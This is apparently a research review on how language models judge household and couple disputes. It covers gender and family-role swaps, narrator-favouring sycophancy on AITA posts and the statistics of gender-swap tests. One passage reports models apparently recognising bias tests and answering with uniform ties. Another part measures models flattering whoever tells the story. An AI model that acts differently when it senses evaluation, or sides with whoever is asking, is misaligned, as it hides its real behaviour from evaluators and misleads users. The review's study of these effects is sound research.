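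Typecasting by gender predicts the opposite, because it implies that people see a father's choices as more deliberate than a mother's. People's judgments fit better with an expectation that mothers provide care and fathers provide income, which explains both why people give mothers more custody and why they make fewer allowances for mothers when work takes them away from a child. *Perceptions of Mothers' and Fathers' Responsibility for Children's Behavior* also found that young adults held mothers more responsible for children's internalizing problems, such as anxiety.

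The evidence for models is weaker but points the same way. The most striking credible result is that Claude and Gemini gave an advantage to the parent who had taken leave, whether or not that parent was named, when that parent moved the children. Typecasting should matter most in cases of violence, but the largest gaps there are in Claude's figures, which are doubtful, and Gemini shows almost none. A version in which Adam took the parental leave would help separate the explanations. The models would be responding to who had cared for the children if his share rose to match Eve's, and to gender if it stayed low.

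*RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave models stories in which two of a person's roles conflict, as when a researcher with a deadline learns that their child has a high fever, and had them choose which role to put first. The stories used identical expectations for female, male and neutral roles, but GPT-4.1 gave female family roles such as mother a priority score of 29.3%, compared with 34.5% for male roles and 36.2% for neutral ones such as parent. This is a reason for caution about concluding that models expect more care from mothers, because a model that did should have ranked their family duties higher.

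### Parents, children and other relatives

Mothers and fathers are both parents, so comparing them tests the effect of gender, not of family role. There is almost no direct evidence on whether models favour parents over their children, or one kind of relative over another. Sharma and colleagues found that gender had a weaker effect in family disputes, but they pooled all relatives. Levy and colleagues varied roles only between spouses. Shin and colleagues cover 18 family roles but pair each one only with a role outside the family, so they never compare a parent's claim with a child's.

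*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and varied how close the witness was to the culprit, from stranger to family member. The closer the relationship, the less often the models favoured reporting the culprit. This effect was strongest when the models predicted what people would do. When they were asked whether reporting is right, the typical reporting rate stayed above 90% in every model. The study used a parent, a sibling and a son or daughter as interchangeable examples of family, so the published results don't show whether the models would protect a father more than a son.

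*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that people's judgments changed a great deal when, for example, someone broke a law for a parent instead of a stranger, while many models' judgments changed less or inconsistently. If this also holds for quarrels at home, models may give too little weight to what relatives owe one another. But the paper doesn't show whose side models would take when two relatives disagree.

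Researchers have tested gender far more than family role. No published experiment appears to keep a family dispute the same while swapping the parent and the adult child, or while replacing a mother with a mother-in-law or a sibling. Such a test could compare a father who refuses to lend his adult daughter money for rent with a daughter who refuses her father the same loan. Different verdicts could be justified, so researchers would also need people's verdicts on both versions. A model would show a bias of its own only if swapping the roles changed its verdicts more than it changed people's, or in a different direction.

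## Telling the same dispute from the other side

Swapping genders or family roles still leaves the same person telling the story. In a real quarrel, both partners can ask a chatbot, and each will describe their own side. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expands their 2025 study of narrators whom the forum had blamed, and tests whether models support whoever is telling the story. On average, eleven models excused the narrator in both tellings of the same conflict 48% of the time.

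### Both sides not at fault

Cheng and colleagues started with 2,000 r/AmItheAsshole posts whose narrators the forum had excused. A language model picked out the disputes in which the other person was clearly in the wrong, and GPT-4o rewrote these from that person's side. This produced 1,591 pairs. Each model read the two versions separately and could answer only YTA or NTA. A model that agreed with the forum would excuse the original narrator and blame the new one.

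In one original post, the narrator asks whether it was wrong to turn off location sharing with a jealous girlfriend. In the rewritten version, the girlfriend is the narrator, and she asks whether it was wrong to want her boyfriend to keep it on. When the models could answer freely, Google's Gemini blamed her and called his refusal a healthy boundary, while GPT-4o wrote that nobody was at fault.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash excused both narrators least often, each in 15% of pairs. GPT-5 did so in 22% of pairs, GPT-4o in 40% and Llama 3 8B in 68%. A model that judged each narrator by coin toss would excuse both in 25% of pairs. One that excused 70% of narrators at random would excuse both in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), close to the average in the study.

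A model can excuse both narrators and still be consistent. A person could reasonably think that neither partner in the location dispute did anything wrong, and the two-answer scheme has no label for that. Some rewritten posts are also about different conduct than the originals. For example, one original narrator asks whether it was wrong not to give a niece money for her graduation, and in the rewritten version the niece asks whether she is wrong to feel disappointed.

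The rewriting instructions may also have caused scoring errors. GPT-4o was told to replace "Am I the asshole" with a question about whether the *other* person was. Wherever it did so, NTA would have excused the same person in both versions, and the scoring would have counted a consistent answer as a contradiction. In most of the published examples, the question is still about the narrator, so this probably affected only some pairs.

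Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, so the published average of 48% is probably too high, but bad rewriting doesn't explain all of it.

Newer models still often excuse both sides, and the rate depends on how people access them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the pairs to four models through both the public chat apps and the programming interfaces that developers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash excused both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but 43.0% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. In the apps, the result was the same in all three repetitions for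 91.4% of pairs, so random variation can't explain differences this large. Most published tests use programming interfaces, so their figures may not match what couples see in the apps.

### Flattery or a one-sided story

A model might excuse both narrators because it tends to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, or because it accepts each account as true when given no other. Cheng and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, at least for short verdicts. When they rewrote the posts in the third person, so that users were no longer asking about themselves, GPT-4o's rate of excusing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%. Llama 3 8B's fell from 68% to 64%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%.

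This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may still assume that the main character is the user. In a separate set of advice questions, some models kept addressing the person as "you" after the same kind of rewriting.

A stricter test gives the model both accounts at once. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 60 disputes, including conflicts over loans, inheritance and custody. Each prompt contains both parties' versions of the same facts and labels one party "me" and the other "them". The researchers then swap the labels and the order of the stories. If the verdict follows the "me" label, missing information can't be the reason, because every prompt includes both sides.

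### Rewording one side of the story

Even when the same person tells the story, the wording can change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 disputes posted on the forum between January and March 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash edited each one in eleven ways, and four other models gave 129,156 verdicts on the edited versions. Three of the edits were trivial, such as adding a sentence about the weather, two changed what the researchers call the point of view, and six added persuasive phrases. The table shows how often the edits changed a model's usual verdict.

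| Model | Trivial edits | Point of view | Persuasive phrases | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Trivial edits probably have a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the flips that follow them to noise. They reason that the average flip rate of 7.5% is within the models' noise floors of roughly 4% to 13%. But GPT-4.1's flip rate is nearly twice its own floor. The two measures also differ, because the floor counts every dispute in which three answers were not all the same, while the flip rate compares one new answer with the majority of three. Noise alone would produce a higher rate on the first measure than on the second.

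Both point-of-view edits keep the original narrator's side, so their much higher rate doesn't mean that a quarter of verdicts change when the other partner tells the story. The third-person version, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The first-person version flipped 21.3%, although the original posts were already in the first person. It mainly replaces the forum's language, changing "AITA" to "Am I at fault", for example. The researchers also adapted their instructions to each format. Much of the apparent effect of point of view may therefore come from removing the forum's language or changing the instructions.

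In one dispute, the narrator's girlfriend, who often becomes anxious after drinking tea or coffee, asked for a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it, but she felt judged and worried that she could no longer talk about her anxiety. Three of the four models found nobody at fault, and the fourth blamed her.

The researchers then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models switched to blaming the narrator, although the researchers had expected them to side with a confident narrator. Claude called the behaviour "paternalistic", and Qwen called the narrator judgmental. Across all the tests of this dispute, 24 of the 26 flips went from excusing the narrator to blaming them.

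Self-justifying phrases backfired in other disputes too, raising the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points on average. The largest shift towards blame, 4.3 points, came from adding that other people thought the narrator was wrong. Both results are evidence against the idea that models simply agree with whatever users believe about themselves. They also show how much a borderline verdict can depend on how confident the narrator sounds, though a person might also be harsher on someone who shows no doubt.

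### From a verdict to advice

The form of the question had a larger effect than any of these edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models 100 unedited disputes, once with instructions to choose a label and once with no instructions. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% with the label instructions to 9.2% without them. The 38.2% doesn't represent ordinary use, because the researchers chose equal numbers of disputes from four categories of blame, based on GPT-4.1's answers. The two percentages can still be compared, because the models judged the same disputes both times.

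Free answers that gave no verdict made up 21.0% of the total, but they can't explain the whole fall. Even if every one of them had blamed the narrator, the share blaming the narrator would have reached only 30.2%, still eight points below the share with labels.

The larger sample for this part of the study contained 1,200 original and edited texts. Changing the form of the question switched verdicts from blaming the narrator to excusing them 1,715 times, and from excusing to blaming 395 times, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. Shared fault counted as blame, so the shift towards excusing narrators is not just a shift from sole to shared blame.

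Some format changes altered the verdicts without such a clear direction. On the 100 unedited disputes, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of labels, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Four models designed to reason at length before answering were not much steadier, with a flip rate of 19.4%.

A gentle answer can still tell users that they are wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite comments blaming the narrator so that the comments also acknowledged the narrator's perspective. The rewritten comments kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but they scored considerably higher on common measures of sycophancy. In an experiment with 200 people, participants preferred the gentler versions, even when they thought the narrator was in the wrong.

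The same problem affects ELEPHANT's measures of tone. In free answers, the models validated both narrators' feelings in 60% of pairs, but this doesn't show that they excused both. A good adviser could tell the jealous girlfriend that her fear is understandable but that she should still stop tracking her boyfriend. The fall from 38.2% to 9.2% is better evidence of leniency because it concerns fault. However, another model inferred the verdicts from the advice and could have missed some tactful criticism.

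### Softer or harder on narrators than people

Studies disagree about whether models treat narrators more leniently than people do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that models sided with the narrator in 51% of forum posts where the human consensus did not. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that three of four models blamed narrators slightly more than people did.

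Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of disputes. People had blamed every narrator in the set, so a model could disagree with them only by being more lenient. The 51% shows that models excuse many people whom the forum blames, but not whether they are harsher than the forum in other disputes.

Liu and colleagues used 131 relationship disputes on which people were evenly divided, so models could lean either way. The models rated blame from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). GPT-4o averaged 2.86, compared with a human average of 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick also scored below 3, but Qwen3 did not. The gap for GPT-4o is small, and the human average comes from people who chose one side or the other rather than using the five-point scale. The result is weak evidence that models are harsh on narrators, but it does count against a general rule that models favour them.

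The form of the question could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Liu and colleagues asked whether "the author" or "the others" were wrong, which requires the model to judge other people's quarrel. Someone who describes a fight and asks for help wants advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results show that this change can make the same model far more lenient in the same dispute. A model could therefore be slightly harsher than people when it has to assign fault and much gentler when it gives advice.

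The form of the question is only part of the explanation, though. Sharma and colleagues also asked for labels, and two of their four models blamed narrators less often than the forum did in every version, while Qwen did so in none. Leniency towards narrators is therefore best established for open advice. When models choose a label, leniency depends on the model and on which disputes the researchers include.

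### "I", "you" and "as a man"

To isolate the effect of grammar, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) removed the story almost entirely in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*. They took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and wrote 26 variants of each. The variants changed "I" to "you", "she", "they" or a name, and some added a phrase such as "as a woman". Nine models labelled all 14,850 sentences, including the originals, as fair or unfair.

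The models called third-person sentences fair more often and second-person sentences less often. Writing "I" did not give a claim a special advantage, which fits the finding that rewriting disputes in the third person hardly changed how often models excused both sides. In stories, models may be lenient towards narrators more because of what they choose to tell than because of the pronoun.

Gender had the strongest effect. The models favoured non-binary people and were harder on men. Grok 4, the most accurate model, was 19.6% more likely to judge third-person singular sentences about a non-binary person as fair, and 22.9% more likely to judge second-person plural sentences about men as unfair.

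These figures don't necessarily reflect how models treat men in general, because the added phrases can change the claim. "I, as a man, deserve a raise because I work hard" can suggest that being a man is part of the reason for the raise, which a reader might object to. The sentences also don't involve another person who is harmed. The results are therefore better evidence that small grammatical changes affect moral labels than that a model will blame a husband more than a wife. The weakest model was also right only 53% of the time, when guessing would get 50%, so its labels are weak evidence about moral judgment of any kind.

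### When each partner asks

For a couple, the main risk is that each partner comes away with a verdict against the other, which could make a quarrel harder to settle. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which support from a model made people less willing to apologise and take responsibility for what they had done.

When a man and a woman each tell their side of a dispute, a difference in the model's verdicts can also look like gender bias, because switching sides reverses the genders of the narrator and the other partner. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided ELEPHANT's method for this reason in *Sweet Talkers*, a study of romantic advice. They kept the same speaker and changed only the attitude the question expressed.

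Researchers could instead combine a narrator swap with a gender swap. The table applies this to the quarrel about the master's degree, using invented percentages.

| Who refuses to move | Who tells the story | Model blames the partner who refused |
|---|---|---|
| the man | the man | 30% |
| the man | the woman | 60% |
| the woman | the woman | 20% |
| the woman | the man | 50% |

In this example, blame for the partner who refuses rises 30 points when the other partner tells the story, whether that narrator is a man or a woman. Blame is also ten points higher when a man refuses a woman than when a woman refuses a man. A researcher needs all four rows to separate these effects. The first two show only that the model blames the man twice as often when his girlfriend tells the story, which could be mistaken for a tendency to favor women's accounts. This test needs labels that record the counter-party's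 fault as well as the narrator's.

Differences in how men and women write can cause the same confusion. Suppose that 60% of men's posts and 20% of women's mention friends who think the narrator is wrong. If that remark adds 4.3 points to the rate of blame, as it did on average in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, even a model that ignored gender would blame men about 1.7 points more often. Sharma and colleagues found a net shift of similar size, 1.6 points, in GPT-5 mini when only the narrator's gender changed.

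Swapping the genders in a single post avoids this problem, but it also removes any real difference in how men and women describe a quarrel. A model could pass this test and still treat husbands and wives differently when they write in their own words.

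## What a gender-swap test detects and what it misses

Editing one story into two versions that differ only in gender makes each dispute its own control. If a model blames the partner who refuses to move in both versions, or excuses that partner in both, the pair provides no evidence about the effect of gender. Only pairs in which the verdict changes are informative, so the test counts how many of them favor the man and how many favor the woman.

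Sharma and colleagues used McNemar's test on their Reddit disputes. The test looks at the verdicts that flip when the genders are swapped. If gender makes no difference, a flip is as likely to favour the man as the woman, so the number favouring women behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, as *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* explains.

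This is true however lenient the model is. Suppose it blames the narrator of a particular dispute with probability q, whichever version it reads. The chance that it blames the man and excuses the woman is q(1 − q), and so is the chance that it does the reverse. So even a model that excuses 95% of narrators will split its random flips evenly between the two directions.

Random flips can't create an asymmetry, but they can make one look smaller. Suppose gender causes 100 flips in 1,000 disputes, and 80 of them favour the woman. If random variation adds 50 flips in each direction, the share favouring the woman falls from 80% to 65%, although the net shift is still 60 disputes.

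### How many disputes a test needs

The number of flips needed to detect an asymmetry is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Here p is the true share of flips that favour women. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real asymmetry. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* uses the same conventional thresholds. The standard deviation of a single flip is 0.5 if there is no asymmetry and √(p(1 − p)) if there is one.

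In Sharma and colleagues' study, DeepSeek flipped in 6.3% of comparisons, and 64% of the flips favoured women. With p = 0.64, the formula gives [(0.98 + 0.403) / 0.14]², or about 98 flips. At that flip rate, a researcher would need about 1,550 pairs to get that many flips. The table applies the same calculation to other results from the study.

| Model and whose gender changes | Flip rate | Flips favouring women | Flips needed | Pairs needed |
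|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, counter-party | 12.0% | 84% | 15 | 120 |
| DeepSeek, both comparisons pooled | 6.3% | 64% | 98 | 1,550 |
| GPT-5 mini, narrator | 9.4% | 58% | 300 | 3,200 |
| Qwen, narrator | 17.6% | 53% | 2,200 | 12,400 |

These are minimum figures. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the exact conditional version of the test, a cautious choice for small samples, has considerably less power and so needs more pairs. The formula also assumes that flips are independent, so each pair should come from a different dispute.

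In 40 handwritten swaps of the counter-party's gender, the DeepSeek model would produce two or three flips and GPT-5 mini about five. Even if all five favoured the woman, the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance, which requires at least six flips in the same direction. A few dozen swaps are therefore too few to establish whether a model has an asymmetry of the size found so far, and finding no difference in them is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

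### Changing gender and nothing else

If researchers swap both people's genders at once, they can't tell whose gender mattered, so they should change one at a time. Changing one partner's gender turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex one, so they also need to check that this isn't what caused the result. Sharma and colleagues did so by repeating their analysis without couples.

In Sharma and colleagues' audit, 8% of rewrites didn't convey the narrator's intended gender. In the worst case, all of these read as the opposite gender, and the measured effect would be 84% of the true one (92% minus 8%). Correcting for that would raise GPT-5 mini's net shift for the narrator from 1.6 points to about 1.9, still far below the 8.1 points for the counter-party. Researchers can reduce this error by asking people which gender each person in a rewrite seems to be and discarding rewrites that don't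 convey the intended one.

Even a successful gender swap changes the wording as well as the gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrase test, the swap result would have looked like evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

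Repeating the identical question doesn't show whether a changed answer comes from the gender swap or from rewording in general. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues edited the gender or style of patients' descriptions and tested two Llama models. The edits changed the answers more than repetition did in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 the effect no longer stood out when compared with paraphrases. The paraphrase should also change about as much text as the swap does. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%.

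This criticism weakens conclusions about how often verdicts flip much more than conclusions about which gender the flips favour. There is no obvious reason why paraphrasing would favour women, so sensitivity to wording can't easily explain why most of GPT-5 mini's flips did. Changing the counter-party's gender usually alters more words than changing the narrator's, which could help explain why it causes more flips, but not why those flips are more one-sided.

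A language model used to swap the genders in an account could soften the tone whenever it produces a female narrator. A fixed procedure that fills in gendered words, like the one in *Harsher on Male?*, avoids that risk.

Swapping names instead of stated genders can change more than gender, because names also suggest social class and how foreign someone is, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency-room decisions, separates the effects of name and gender. One version turns "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into a male patient with the same name, another replaces Keisha with Aaliyah and keeps the gender, and a third removes both name and gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each group, so that the effect of one unusual name isn't mistaken for a group effect.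 Age-and-gender tags such as "29m" avoid the associations that names carry, but they make gender more conspicuous.

### Labels, open answers and verdicts that never move

A model that seems biased when it chooses a label can seem fair when it answers freely. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 360 questions about men and women in several formats. A typical question describes a boy and a girl in a maths class and asks which is bad at maths. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text.

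Part of that change may be evasion, since models avoided a definite answer more often in free text. A model that declines to say who is bad at maths may still hold the stereotype. In disputes, too, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three ways of asking for them. A test should therefore collect both labels and open answers. The asymmetry in household disputes appears in both, since Sharma and colleagues found it in labels and *Harsher on Male?* found it in open answers.

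The order of the labels can also affect which one a model chooses. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested twelve models, most built for automated decisions. Swapping two of the options changed from 0% to 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model. A researcher who always lists "at fault" first can't tell how much the order contributes to the rate of blame, so each question should appear in both orders.

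A model that almost always gives the same verdict will rarely change it when the genders are swapped, even if the model is biased. The DeepSeek model in Sharma and colleagues' study excused about 96% of narrators, so its low flip rate is weak evidence of even-handedness. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a more extreme case in Jev, a commercial model that answered "unknown" to 99.5% of questions that didn't give enough information to answer. The probabilities it gave the other options still leaned towards stereotypes.

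Yang and colleagues show how much a test can miss if it only counts changed answers. They had Qwen3-32B decide whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But rewriting a man as a woman lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%. Most biographies were so clear that even this shift didn't change the answer.

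If a model reports probabilities, researchers should compare those as well as the verdicts. Many commercial models don't report them, but researchers can ask for a blame rating from 1 to 10 or choose disputes in which the verdict is close. Close disputes make an asymmetry easier to find, but the results overstate how often it would affect an ordinary user.

### Tests that models recognise

A model may answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rank four job candidates, loan applicants or patients. When the files were identical except for names that signalled race, the result was a tie every time. When the models were asked what such requests were for, 89% of their free-form answers described a test of fairness or bias. That figure fell to 2% when the files also differed in quality.

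The ties don't prove that the models suppressed a preference, because the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. Still, a test that always produces a tie can't reveal a preference. Household swap tests usually show the model one version at a time, which makes the comparison harder for it to detect. Researchers can make it harder still by using a new chat for each version and varying incidental details.

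Afterwards, testers can ask the model what it thought the request was for, but they shouldn't offer a list of answers. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered one, the models also described 74% of control requests, which contained no racial contrast, as fairness tests.

### How irrelevant context changes the result

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that a single irrelevant sentence can change measured gender bias. Five models had to fill in a missing "he" or "she" for a person in a sentence, such as a mechanic who calls a customer about a finished repair. Four of the five tended to choose the pronoun that fit stereotypes about such roles.

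Kumar and colleagues then added a sentence that referred to the customer as a man or a woman. Although this gave no information about the mechanic, the link with stereotypes weakened or disappeared. In most models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's pronoun. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the answers didn't fit a fixed leaning that the extra sentence only shifted up or down.

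In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found similar instability when they kept the stereotype the same but changed the place, time or audience mentioned in the prompt. Presenting the observer as an outsider to the group shifted the rate of stereotyped answers by up to 13 percentage points.

Neither study tested blame. A sentence about a mechanic gives a model almost no other context, whereas a Reddit post averages about 350 words and contains plenty. Sharma and colleagues also still found the asymmetry when they instructed models to answer as a person from each of 19 countries. Context is therefore a bigger problem for one-sentence tests, such as the question about preventing a nuclear apocalypse, than for full disputes. But people often describe a quarrel in the middle of a long conversation, and a researcher could test the effect of this by placing the same dispute after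 several unrelated messages.

### Whether gender is a detachable detail

Even a perfectly executed swap faces a more basic objection, which is that nobody can change gender and leave the conduct the same. The argument has four steps:

1. Two versions of a dispute must receive the same verdict only if they describe the same conduct.
2. What a person did includes what the act meant to the other person and how dangerous it was likely to be.
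3. Between partners and relatives, both meaning and danger depend partly on gender.
4. Changing the gender can therefore change the conduct, so a different verdict isn't necessarily a double standard.

The first premise is hard to reject. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) similarly argues that different answers to two phrasings are not evidence of failure if the phrasings can reasonably mean different things. The third premise also has some support, since men are on average stronger and women are more likely to be injured when a couple fights.

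Swapping the gender in a question can also change what its other words mean. Across the ten models that Bolzoni and Capraro tested, the average gap between male and female victims was 2.13 points for "abuse" and 0.78 for "torture". The gap may be larger for "abuse" because "abuse a woman" suggests a different act from "abuse a man", in which case the two questions weren't about the same conduct.

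Researchers in other fields accept part of the objection in practice. *EQUITRIAGE* does not swap the gender of 22 patients with complaints such as pregnancy or prostate trouble. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests how models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases and excludes cases where the law makes a characteristic relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures whether a model is sensitive to gender, and that relying on such a factor is sometimes appropriate.

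An act's meaning and danger matter, but gender is a poor measure of either once the story gives the facts. If strength matters, the model should compare the strength of the two people involved. Where the story leaves out facts, statistics about men and women may improve a guess about what happened. But blame depends on what a person did and could foresee, and nobody should bear more of it because other people of the same gender behave worse.

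Suppose one spouse blocks the kitchen door during an argument and the other shoves them aside. The spouse in the doorway stumbles but isn't hurt. The objection is strongest here because a man who is 30 kilograms heavier than his wife knows that his shove is more likely to injure her than hers is to injure him.

The story in a gender-swap test can state both people's size, whether either was afraid and whether there had been violence before. If the verdict still changes with gender, the model is applying a double standard. If the verdict no longer changes, the model had been using gender to estimate danger, which would still be unfair to a small man whose wife is stronger.

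A chatbot can give advice about safety without deciding who was more to blame. Even a small chance of serious violence justifies asking whether the person who was shoved feels safe, and average differences between men and women may affect how urgent that question is. Since men also suffer severe violence, a sensible chatbot would ask a husband who was shoved as well as a wife.

A dispute over housework involves no danger, so the objection rests only on what the behavior means to each spouse. Suppose both spouses work full-time and one refuses to do any of the cooking. A wife may take her husband's refusal to mean he thinks cooking is a woman's job, while a husband is less likely to conclude that his wife thinks it is a man's job.

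That difference could matter if he does think so, but the story can state what he thinks, along with each spouse's working hours and chores. If those facts are the same, the refusal leaves the other spouse with the same amount of work, and blaming the husband more would mean blaming him for an attitude he may not have.

If models were responding to real differences in danger, as the objection holds, gender should matter most in cases of violence. *Harsher on Male?* only partly supports this, and housework strengthened the asymmetry in two of the models Sharma and colleagues tested. The objection may justify some individual flips, particularly where a story leaves out facts about danger, but the results so far make it a weak defence of the overall pattern.

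### Unequal treatment and unequal error

A gender-swap test detects unequal treatment, where a model judges the same case differently when the gender changes. The test alone can't measure unequal error, where a model gets more cases wrong for one gender than for the other, because that requires a correct answer for each case.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented example. The real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, but a model proposes 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model treats the two groups very differently, yet its error is 50 months for each.

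A model that ignores gender entirely but often fails to recognise financial control would pass every gender-swap test. If more wives than husbands asked about partners who controlled their money, the model would still fail more wives.

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Among the 16 models that Hu and colleagues tested on a wide range of characteristics, those whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to show more bias, possibly because the real sentences contain bias that an accurate model reproduces. The same problem could arise when forum verdicts are the standard for accuracy. Researchers could get a better standard by having experts judge a version of each dispute that says "partner" throughout, which would reduce the influence of the experts' assumptions about men and women.

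### What an adequate test would include

An adequate test would use roughly 1,500 or more disputes, each written in four gendered versions and one neutral version. Models may assume a gender even in the neutral version. With no gender cue, three of the five models Kumar and colleagues tested leaned towards "he", so researchers should ask which gender the model assumed.

The test would also present every dispute from both sides, to distinguish favouring women from favouring whoever is asking. It would repeat each question, because how much answers vary by chance depends on the type of decision. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a medical test in which repeating the question changed 2.2% of answers about intensive care but 17.9% of those about controlled drugs. The test would collect both labels and open answers, and remove gendered words from the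 open answers before anyone scored them.

With 1,550 disputes, five versions, two narrators, three runs and two answer formats, each model would give 93,000 answers. That is feasible, since Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected more than 1.6 million decisions. Writing the other person's account without adding or losing facts is harder, and people would need to check each account. No published test of household disputes appears to combine all these features.

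## Whether training removes the asymmetry

No published study appears to have tested a method for removing gender asymmetries from verdicts on disputes between two people. The evidence comes from comparisons of existing models and from attempts to reduce gender bias in other tasks. The comparisons seem to conflict. One suggests that safety training reduces the asymmetry in household disputes, while another suggests that post-training creates much of it.

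### Safety-trained models

Levy and colleagues counted seven of their thirteen models as safety-trained because the developers had reported measures such as filtering the training data or learning from human feedback, though not all of these measures targeted bias. The researchers concluded that the measures help, based mainly on three OpenAI models, each built on the one before, of which only GPT-3.5-turbo counted as safety-trained. When choosing between a husband and a wife, text-davinci-002 sided with the wife 82% of the time, text-davinci-003 74% and GPT-3.5-turbo 66%.

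Almost half of that fall came between the two models classed as not safety-trained, so other changes between versions may explain the rest too. Levy and colleagues assumed that text-davinci-003 lacked safety training, because OpenAI had not stated otherwise. They acknowledge that they had no two models that differed only in safety training.

Results from the other models don't support the conclusion that safety training reduces the bias. Without the two text-davinci models, the remaining four models that lacked safety training chose the woman 61% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the seven safety-trained models. On the 80 disputes written by GPT-4, the averages were 60% for three models without safety training and 64% for six with it. Meta put both Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B through extensive safety training, but Llama 2 had a bias score of 0.218 on the original disputes and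 Llama 3 had a score of 0.700. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that safety training made the bias worse.

### Before and after post-training

*Harsher on Male?* offers a better comparison because it includes a base model and post-trained models of the same size from one family, Alibaba's Qwen3. The table shows how often each version fully blamed narrators who had mistreated a partner. The last column gives the gap for disputes with strangers and coworkers. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

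| Version | Men fully blamed | Women fully blamed | Gap, partners (points) | Gap, public disputes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% | 15.7% | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3% | 15.7% | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7% | 17.0% | 23.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 14.4% | 25.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.3% | 11.8% | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 23.3% | 25.6 | 12.9 |
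| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.5% | 33.1% | 38.4 | 6.7 |

In disputes between partners, the gap between men and women widened with model size. Larger models also gave full blame more often, which leaves more room for a gap, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, because the odds of full blame were 1.3 times as high for men as for women in the smallest model and 4.0 times as high in the 8B model. In public disputes, the gap in full blame shrank with model size until it disappeared, so the paper's conclusion that scaling makes the bias worse doesn't hold for every measure.

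In disputes between partners, instruction tuning widened the gap in full blame from 7.5 points to 25.6. The base model used more punitive words for women than for men (1.6 per answer against 0.5), while the Instruct version used more for men (5.3 against 1.9). In public disputes, tuning widened the gap in full blame only slightly and narrowed the gap in punitive words from 3.2 to 1.2.

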